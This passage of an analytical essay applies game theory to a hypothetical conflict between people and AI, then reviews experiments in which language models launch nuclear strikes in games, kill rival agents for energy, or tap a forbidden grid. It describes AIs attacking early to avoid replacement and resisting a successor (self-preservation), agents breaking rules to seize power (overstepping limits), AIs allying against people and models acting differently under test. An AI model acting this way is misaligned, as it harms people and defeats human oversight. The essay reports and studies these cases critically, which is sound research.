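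The result depends on the AI setting the later terms. If it fought in the second round, it could expect 0.76, so it would also accept a deal that left people 0.24. Peace would then be worth 1.24 to people, and they would have no reason to attack.

Better terms are not enough to prevent war if the AI stays dominant for longer. With two rounds after the power shift instead of one, people could expect 1.68 from attacking immediately and at most 1.48 from peace, whoever set the terms. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that if both sides care enough about the distant future, no series of short-term deals can prevent war, because a concession today can't make up for a permanent loss of power.

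### Why the speed of the shift matters

Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, shows that bargaining must fail if the power shift is larger than what peace would save. He measures the shift by how much more the rising side could get from fighting later. He notes that shifts this large may be uncommon, because the weakening side can often respond by spending more on weapons.

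A slower shift in power is easier to manage. Suppose the prize of 1 arrives every year forever, and each side values next year's prize at 90% of this year's. All the prizes together are then worth 10. A war would leave 8 of that, so people with a 70% chance of winning can expect 5.6 from attacking now.

If people's chance of winning will fall to 5% next year, waiting a year and then fighting is worth only 0.36 to them. The AI would have to give them another 5.24 to keep the peace, but this year's prize is worth just 1. If their chance instead falls by five percentage points a year, waiting is worth 4.68, and the AI can make up the difference by giving them 0.92 of this year's prize. It can keep the peace the same way every year. After 13 years people would be just as weak as in the first case, but neither side would have had a reason to fight.

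This supports Goldstein's proposals to limit how fast AI capabilities grow and to prevent AI systems from improving themselves. Declining states usually can't control how fast their rivals grow, as Sparta couldn't with Athens, but people still largely decide how fast AI improves. But they don't decide together, and each company profits from training a stronger model.

A visible power shift may also be easier to prevent. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by the political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro that the most dangerous shifts come from deliberate military build-ups, which take years to produce results. If rivals can see a build-up, they can threaten to attack before it is complete, and the threat should deter it. On this argument, war requires uncertainty about whether a build-up is under way, as in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq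 over a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist.

The argument applies only partly to AI. Outsiders can see a huge data centre, but not a better training method. Threatening an AI also wouldn't stop a company from training its successor, because the AI usually doesn't make that decision.

### Deals that change the balance of power

Some agreements would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are agreements on whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may keep an off switch. Any compromise on self-improvement makes the AI somewhat stronger, and an AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, so each side has reason to fear what the other will demand next.

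Handing over resources has a similar effect. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after an English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. In one version of their model, an AI has a 50% chance of winning a war, plus 4 percentage points for every tenth of the resources it holds, and each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of all resources by fighting. An AI that holds a tenth can expect 0.44 of the resources from war. If people raise its share to 0.44 to keep the peace, its chance of winning rises to about 68%, and it can then expect 0.58 from war. The AI would prefer war until it held two-thirds of the resources. People would then have a third, which is less than the 0.36 they could have expected by fighting at the start.

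People might avoid this problem by handing over resources a little at a time, each time in exchange for a short period of peace. Baliga and Sjöström show that this can work if the AI's power grows smoothly with its resources. It can fail if one more transfer would suddenly shift the balance of power. For an AI, that transfer might be the last part of the chip supply chain that still needed people. Renting the AI computing power by the month would be safer than giving it a data centre, because people could end the rental if it broke the agreement.

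### When the AI is the one losing power

AI systems could grow stronger as a group even if any particular model would soon be replaced. In an interview recorded in February 2025, *The 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, Ryan Greenblatt discusses AIs that might attempt a takeover early because newer models with different preferences could otherwise replace them.

In the two-round example, an AI that expected its developer to replace it after the first round would get nothing in the second, but could expect 0.48 from fighting now. People could prevent a war by giving it 0.48 of the first prize, which would leave them 1.52 in total, more than the 1.12 they could expect from war. But they would have to believe that it would otherwise fight, and a harmless AI would have the same reason to ask for a share.

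People could instead promise to keep supporting the AI's goals after retiring it. The AI would then face the commitment problem, since a retired model couldn't punish people for breaking their word. The two problems could also occur together. People might want to act before AI grew stronger, while the current model wanted to act before they replaced it.

### Fear of a surprise attack

Two sides can go to war because each fears the other will attack first, even if neither expects to lose power over time. The economist Thomas Schelling described this danger in a 1958 paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagines going downstairs with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

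In Schelling's numerical example, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks by surprise gets 0.5, and its victim loses 0.5. Peace is best for both sides, but one might still attack through a mistake or because it isn't thinking rationally.

If there is a 20% chance of this, the other side can expect 0.7 from holding back and 0.4 from striking first, so it should hold back. If the chance is 60%, it can expect 0.1 from holding back and 0.2 from striking first, so it should strike. Striking first becomes the better choice above 50%. If surprise were more decisive, so that the attacker got 0.9 and the victim lost 0.9, a risk of just over 10% would be enough to justify an attack.

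Schelling found that if both sides are rational and know the risk of a mistake, worrying about each other's worries does not make small fears of attack grow. Either that risk is already high enough to make one side attack, or the extra layers of worry make no difference.

The result changes when each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms, which can lead one side to attack by mistake. The other side then has more to fear and may make its own system more sensitive, which increases the danger again.

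People and AI systems could easily misread each other in this way. An AI might mistake routine maintenance for the start of a shutdown, and people might mistake an ordinary backup for an attempt to escape. Goldstein adds that AI systems may decide so quickly that people have to rush their own decisions and so make more errors.

Schelling suggests that each side could visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even help improve the other's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

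For AI, this might mean requiring people to give notice before shutting a system down. Such a rule could reassure an AI that had no wish to attack, but it would also give a hostile AI time to prepare. It therefore makes sense only for systems that people already have good reason to trust.

### Keeping a war limited

If war broke out, both sides might still want to limit the damage. Goldstein models this as a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

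| | People fight a total war | People fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **The AI fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both limit the war, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Human enemies often limit their wars without a formal agreement by relying on what Schelling called focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. A shoreline can be one, and so can the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many of these limits work because they apply to both sides. A country may spare enemy cities so that the enemy will spare its own.

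Goldstein argues that people and AI systems would lack such common ground. An AI might have no civilians or cities to protect, and biological weapons couldn't hurt it. Its data centres might be in human cities, where people could hardly attack them without killing other people.

This may go slightly too far, since data centres are valuable, have fixed locations and are hard to hide. Goldstein himself revives a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish "price lists" for military actions, which could match each human city to a cluster of computers. The match would be imperfect, because destroying a city kills the people in it, while an AI with copies stored elsewhere would lose only some computing power.

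He also suggests making AI systems more like people, separating civilian from military AI, and giving some systems physical bodies. More ambitiously, people could give AI its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war might be confined to its borders. That would create a clear place for the fighting to stop, but it would also give AI a base where people couldn't easily switch it off, and that shift in power could itself start a war.

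Goldstein proposes giving AI systems citizenship in existing democracies or helping them build a democratic state, because democracies almost never fight each other. Voting would be hard to arrange fairly, since an AI could create new voters by copying itself.

### Whether software could make a promise credible

Software might be able to prove that it will keep a promise, which people can't do. DiGiovanni considers this possibility in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI. In the model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, disagree about how to divide a resource.

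Before Alice and Bob bargain, each can commit to a program, which is a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. A program can take the other side's program into account. Alice's might be to demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half. Alice can also make partial commitments first and decide the details after learning more about Bob.

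A commitment like this could solve the problem in the two-round example. If the AI could prove in the first round that it would leave people 0.2 in the second, people would get 1.20 from peace and have no reason to attack.

But an AI that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. If Alice commits to accepting no less than 50% and Bob commits to taking 70%, they will end up in whatever conflict their programs prescribe. Alice might refuse to look at Bob's commitments so that he has nothing to gain by making an aggressive one. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, since Bob might do the same.

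The model leaves out several things that would matter in a deal with people. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, and it doesn't represent the choices of human developers. Today's AI models are also much harder to check than a short program. Even with a copy of an AI model's weights, developers can't reliably tell whether it will keep a promise.

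DiGiovanni mentions interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, as one way to verify an AI's commitments. Tools good enough for that might also reveal the AI's goals, and people could then avoid deploying an AI that wanted to attack them. People would also have to check that the AI couldn't get around its promise by acting through another copy or a successor.

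Even then, only the AI would have proved anything, because it couldn't inspect a government to see whether that government would still respect an agreement after the next election. AIs might therefore find it easier to trust one another than to trust people, which matters when there are more than two sides.

### The three-way duel

With several rivals, an attacker has to consider who will benefit from the fight. Suppose three gladiators have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. When two of them fight, the weaker dies and the stronger loses as much strength as the weaker had. Whoever stays out of the first fight always wins the second. For example, if the strongest gladiator kills the one with strength 4, he has only 1 left and loses to the one with strength 3.

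In a better-known puzzle, three people fight a duel with pistols. One hits the target every time, one hits 80% of the time, and one hits 50%. They draw lots for the order and shoot in that order until only one is alive. Each knows how well the others shoot.

The shooter who never misses and the one who hits 80% of the time should aim at each other, since each is the other's most dangerous opponent. The shooter who hits 50% of the time does best by deliberately missing until one of the other two is dead, and then gets the first shot at the survivor.

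If the perfect shooter fires before the 80% shooter, he kills him. The weakest then gets one shot at the perfect shooter, so each of them survives half the time. If the 80% shooter fires first, he usually kills the perfect shooter but must then face the weakest, who shoots first and wins five times out of nine. *The Truel* calculates that the weakest has the best chance of surviving, averaged over all firing orders. Grinshpan's *A three–way duel* gives the results if the weakest always fires instead.

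| | 100% shot survives | 80% shot survives | 50% shot survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest holds fire at first | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| The weakest always fires | 24% | 31% | 45% |

Holding fire doesn't always help. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* describes a version in which chance decides who shoots each time, so the weakest player can't count on getting the next shot and should fire at the strongest. With hit rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, the players' chances of winning are about 30%, 33% and 37%, so the weakest still does best.

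That advantage disappears if one shooter is far better than the others. With hit rates of 100%, 10% and 5%, the best shot wins about 83% of the time, even though both opponents aim at him. An AI only slightly ahead of its rivals would have good reason to fear becoming everyone's target, while one far ahead could ignore the danger.

The duel also gives the strongest AI a reason to seem weak, so that the other two attack each other first. When only two sides bargain, by contrast, a weak AI may gain by pretending to be strong.

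The duel is a poor guide to whether a fight would begin, because its rules allow only one survivor. Three people who only wanted to stay alive could all refuse to shoot. The duel is more useful for working out whom each side would attack once fighting had started. It also gives an AI a reason to hesitate before removing one rival while another is watching.

### Why alliances form and why they fail

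States often unite against a would-be conqueror because each expects to be next. Napoleon's wars show how much depends on timing. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805 while France defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. The next year Prussia fought France and lost most of its army within weeks, before Russian help could arrive. In 1813 Prussia, Austria and Russia fought France together and won.

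Alliances can fail because each member hopes the others will do the fighting, or because the conqueror offers some members a separate deal. The state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC, after decades of diplomacy aimed at keeping them apart. Alliances against an AI could fail in the same ways, especially if the AI gave one country an advantage over another.

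Alliances don't always preserve peace either. Baliga and Sjöström point out that states can form them to attack as well as to defend. They describe a model by the economist James Jordan in which wealth brings power and war costs nothing. If the players think only about the next move, the distribution of power is stable only when one or two of them dominate. If they think further ahead, many distributions with several powers can be stable, because a player that helps destroy a neighbour may then be vulnerable to attack by its former ally.

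### Whether AIs would side with people

Suppose a leading AI has a strength of 45, people have 35 and a second AI has 20. If the second AI helps the leader defeat people, it will face a power more than twice as strong as itself, whereas helping people defeat the leader would leave it facing a weaker one. Other things being equal, it should side with people.

But the same reasoning works against people while they are the strongest. If people had a strength of 45 and the leading AI had 35, the second AI should help the leading AI. People are far stronger than AI today, so any AI systems with conflicting goals would have more reason to fear people than each other. But these systems are too weak to gain much from an alliance. As AI grows stronger, people might become safer from an alliance of AIs if one system pulled ahead of the rest, though that system would itself be a greater danger.

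Other things matter besides relative strength. People can offer an AI chips, electricity and skilled work, which another AI might not have. AIs from different developers may also have conflicting goals. But people could shut down or replace any of them, which gives them a common interest.

Credible promises could matter most. A weaker AI has reason to side with people only if it expects the leading AI to turn on it later. That reason would disappear if the leading AI could prove that it would share what they won, as DiGiovanni's model allows. People would find it much harder to make a matching offer. Software that lets an AI prove it will keep its promises might make peace with people more reliable, but it could also help AIs unite against them.

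Goldstein suggests making such an alliance harder by building AI systems with very different designs, since systems that think differently may struggle to coordinate. He cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty, who could overpower him together but may fail if they can't coordinate. But people would then have to study each design separately.

He also proposes giving each AI a strong national identity, perhaps with some legal rights, so that it would identify with an existing country instead of with other AIs. Simulations of agents facing rivals can test whether current models form such loyalties, but not whether those loyalties would last in a much stronger system. If they did, a war between all people and all AIs would become less likely, though a war between countries, with people and AIs on both sides, might be no less likely.

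## How current AI models treat rivals in experiments

Most arguments about what an AI would gain from removing its rivals concern systems that don't exist yet, but researchers have put existing language models in games where they can destroy a rival, rob it, help it or back down. Some models destroyed rivals readily, while others almost never did. Often the same model did either, depending on the rules of the game and the wording of its instructions.

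### Destroying a rival that cannot fight back

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in a game where attacking carried no penalty. Each model advised Alpha, a fictional country competing with another, Beta, for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance, and the model chose only Alpha's final move, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). Launching destroyed Beta and won the game immediately.

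Touchent also varied how badly Alpha needed to launch. In one version, Alpha held 10% of the resource and Beta 55%, so launching was the only way to win. In another, each held 30%. In the third, Alpha held 55% and Beta 10%, so Alpha would win without launching. Each model played each version 30 times in English.

| Share of runs in which the model launched | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is already winning |
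|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when Alpha would otherwise lose, while GPT-5.2 and several others launched even when Alpha had almost won. Launching was a sound choice under the game's rules, because it guaranteed victory and Alpha lost nothing by it. Any reason to hold back had to come from outside the rules. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, but some models did. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used moral language in 13 of its 30 answers. It launched in only one of those 13, compared with 11 of the other 17.

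Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that an AI would remove anyone able to stop it. Several models destroyed a rival that was barely a threat, just to make certain of winning. But Touchent had told them that their leaders expected them to win. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The results therefore show how models play to win a game in which destroying a country carries no penalty.

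### Rivals that can strike back

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead nuclear-armed states against one another. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced their intended move and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

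No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal. The mildest choice they made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of moves. In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher. That figure may overstate how often a model fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the higher levels were threats to attack cities.

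Full nuclear war happened only three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen several limited nuclear strikes in one case and a final warning in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out attacks. Claude threatened the enemy's cities in 64% of its games but never launched an all-out attack. It used the threat of destruction to make its opponent give way, which is closer to coercing a rival than to eliminating it.

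The scoring explains much of the aggression. On each turn, the side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made concessions could only lose territory, and peace earned nothing. The models' lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence about how they would bargain if both sides could gain. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that language models tended to cooperate when they played several rounds of games in which one side's gain was not the other's loss.

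GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that training had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance.

Deadlines plausibly made a difference, but the evidence is weak. If they made none, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would still fall in the deadline games about 3% of the time. The deadline games also had more alarming storylines. In one, the instructions warned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that survival required decisive nuclear action first. In another, they described the enemy as planning to overthrow the government and stated that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the experiment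 can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

The story about an imminent attack recreates Schelling's problem of two sides that each fear the other will strike first. In one such game, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In another, Claude began by pulling its forces back because its briefing also mentioned significant gaps in the intelligence, and it eventually won. In every game between a rising and a declining state, Payne also found models arguing for action before the balance of power shifted. They may not have reached this argument on their own, since Claude noted in one of these games that its instructions had described the opportunity as one that might not come again.

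The accidents occurred on 46 turns and made misunderstandings worse. Each time, Payne told the affected player that its move had been unintended, but no model ever explained this to its opponent, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

Models were much less willing to use nuclear weapons when there was no game to win. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and collected about 380,000 answers. Just over half of the scenarios were crises in which the model advised a real country. It could recommend threatening or using conventional force, threatening or using nuclear weapons, or not escalating. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about these crises, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

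GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It launched in all 90 of its English runs in Touchent's game, but almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. The most obvious of the many differences between the two is that only Touchent's game had a winner. GPT-5.2 therefore doesn't have a general policy of destroying its rivals.

### Killing to survive

In other experiments, agents compete for what they need to keep running. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models on a grid as agents. Each agent used 1 unit of energy to stand still and 2 to move, and died when it ran out. In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no other energy available. Either could give energy to the other, or kill it and take what it had. The instructions explained these rules but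 did not ask the agents to stay alive.

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. GPT-4.1, two smaller OpenAI models and two Claude models never attacked. One of the Claude models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3% of its trials.

These percentages come from very few trials, almost certainly six per model. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth. In one condition, GPT-4.1 mini shared energy an average of 2.83 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 6.94. One trial with 17 gifts and five with none would produce those figures.

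GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials. The attack rates of zero are less certain than they look, because a model that attacks 30% of the time has about a 12% chance of never attacking in six trials.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. They told agents to fetch treasure and warned them that the poison in their way would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials, which fits their interpretation. But Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, although it had killed for energy in half of its earlier trials. A strong drive to survive should have made it avoid the poison too. Gemini seems more likely to have been responding to the choices each set of instructions offered, and attacking was one of the few things a starving agent could do.

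The victim in this experiment was also more a source of energy than an obstacle. Killing it let the attacker survive for at most 20 more steps. The result is evidence about competition for resources, but not about whether a model would remove someone who could stop it from completing a task.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested whether models would harm people to get more electrical power. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four agents tried to survive for 13 turns, each using 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The instructions described tapping the grid as forbidden and a major ethical violation.

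Across 570 runs, 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never drew power from the grid. The four agents run by Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it about 31 times per game when power was scarce, and about 20 times even when every agent started with enough to survive. Each tap supplied 10 units, so in the scarce version they took more than 300 units per game, although four agents could use only 52.

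The people who needed the grid had no way to stop Qwen's agents, so those people were not rivals. The agents' behaviour was closer to harming people through indifference while gathering far more power than they needed. It looks like a crude version of the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted, but because most of the power did nothing for the agents' goal, it looks more like a failure to plan than a clever strategy.

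### Whether copies help one another

The four agents in each DECIDE-SIM game were copies of the same model. They could meet and transfer power to one another but almost never did. Among the models that did not draw power from the grid, only about half of the agents survived. In the version with the least power, all four could have survived by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. Sharing a way of thinking didn't make the copies allies. Newer models might plan better, but that alone wouldn't make one copy care whether another survived.

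Experimenters can also give copies of a model different characters. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a group of prehistoric hunter-gatherers, with GPT-5 mini controlling every member. Each game began with two selfish agents, two that cared about their families, two that helped those who would help others in return, and two that helped everyone. All had the basic aim of surviving and having offspring.

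When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked each other, reasoning that another selfish agent was a deadly competitor that would never help them or share its food. Agents that cared about their families also attacked selfish ones before they could become a danger. Such killings were rare, and the agents that helped everyone did not see the others as threats of this kind. Selfishness was a poor strategy overall, as selfish agents or their descendants survived to the end of only 4 of the 20 games, compared with 12 for the agents that helped everyone.

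The experiment somewhat supports the idea that AIs with selfish goals would fear one another. But the agents in these games could see each other's characters, which real rivals could hide. When Zhou and colleagues hid the agents' characters in four other games, the selfish agents revealed theirs by being aggressive and always died out. A cleverer agent might wait until it was strong enough to attack safely.

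GPT-5 mini played all four characters, so its attacks aren't evidence that it is selfish. Zhou and colleagues say that each agent's behaviour followed from its instructions. They wanted to learn which characters would survive.

Agents can also hinder a rival without attacking it. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents use up their means of survival by producing text and can recommend actions to one another. When they competed, some of their advice was self-serving.

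### How much the wording matters

When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to their instructions, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. They take this as a sign that the original attacks were not just strategic play. But if there were six trials in each condition, the change was from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with either wording.

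Touchent found a stronger effect using more runs. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with English instructions and in none with Japanese instructions. To separate the effect of the instruction language from that of the reasoning language, Touchent also told the model to do all its analysis in a particular language. With English instructions, the launch rate was 93% when the model reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese.

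The same model had launched in 40% of runs with English instructions. Adding an order to do all its thinking in English, which it would probably have done anyway, raised the rate to 93%. Touchent suggests that the order made the model concentrate on finding the best strategy. If so, thinking harder can make a model more dangerous when its instructions define success only as winning.

Wording can also make models more restrained. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a war game in which a small Mistral model played eight countries. Asking the model to consider how to reduce tensions before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%. The request added fewer than 50 words to about 1,800 words of instructions. Elbaum and Panter ran only ten games for each version, all with the same model, but the reduction was statistically significant.

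Mohammadi and Yavari found that the timing of such a message matters too. When power was scarce, Qwen's agents tapped the forbidden grid about 31 times per game. When the instructions described guilt in advance, the agents tapped it about 21 times, and some planned to break the rule first and make up for it later. When the simulation instead sent a message only after an agent had tapped the grid, telling it that it felt guilty, the number fell to about 7.

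In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, wording affected the models' advice less than the choice of country did. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike by at most 8 percentage points. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, but in only 10% when they advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since real countries have different nuclear policies.

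Even with identical instructions, models often gave different answers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the crisis questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

An agent with a fixed goal and a settled view of its rivals should not change its decision because someone repeats the question or asks it to reason in Japanese. These results therefore fit Amodei's view that current models don't have a single, coherent goal. Such a model may have no lasting goal of removing anyone, but a carelessly worded instruction could still lead it to attack.

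### From game pieces to real aims

In each of these experiments, the researchers supplied the situation and usually the model's goal. Beta is a fictional country, and a model destroys it by entering a number on a form. The model may have treated this as a game in which nobody would die, much as a person can conquer Europe in a board game without wanting to invade it.

Games can make models look more or less aggressive than they are, so we can't simply discount aggressive results. Some of Touchent's models would play a nuclear game but refuse to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, which suggests that they are more careful when a decision seems real. But GPT-4o attacked less when the instructions described its situation as a game. A model that recognised a test could also behave better than it would elsewhere.

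*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes tests that come closer to real tasks, set in simulated workplaces where several models from 2024 and 2025 acted against a person or a successor AI that threatened their work. These tests are more relevant to the second claim than contests over territory, because the rival was an obstacle to something the model was already doing. However, the workplaces were fictional, and the designers of such tests often leave a model few other ways to finish its task.

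A better test would give a model an ordinary task, put someone in its way and offer several responses, including waiting, negotiating, finding another route and removing the person. Researchers could vary how much the model would lose by choosing each one. Touchent did part of this by varying how much Alpha gained from a launch. Four of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two Gemini models, launched less often when Alpha gained less, though the drop for Gemini 3 Flash was small. But Alpha never lost anything by launching, so the experiment could not show whether the prospect of losing something would have deterred the models that always launched.

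Developers have also replaced the tested models with more capable ones. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and even the newest, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026. None of the experiments included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The older results don't show a trend that we could extend to these newer models. GPT-4.1 never attacked in the starvation trials where the older GPT-4o usually did, but the newer GPT-5.2 launched every time against a defenceless country.

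Experiments of this size would also miss rare behaviour. If a model attacked a rival once in every 1,000 opportunities, 30 runs would include no attacks 97% of the time. That might not matter much for a single adviser whose recommendations people could check, but if a million copies each had one such opportunity, about 1,000 would attack.
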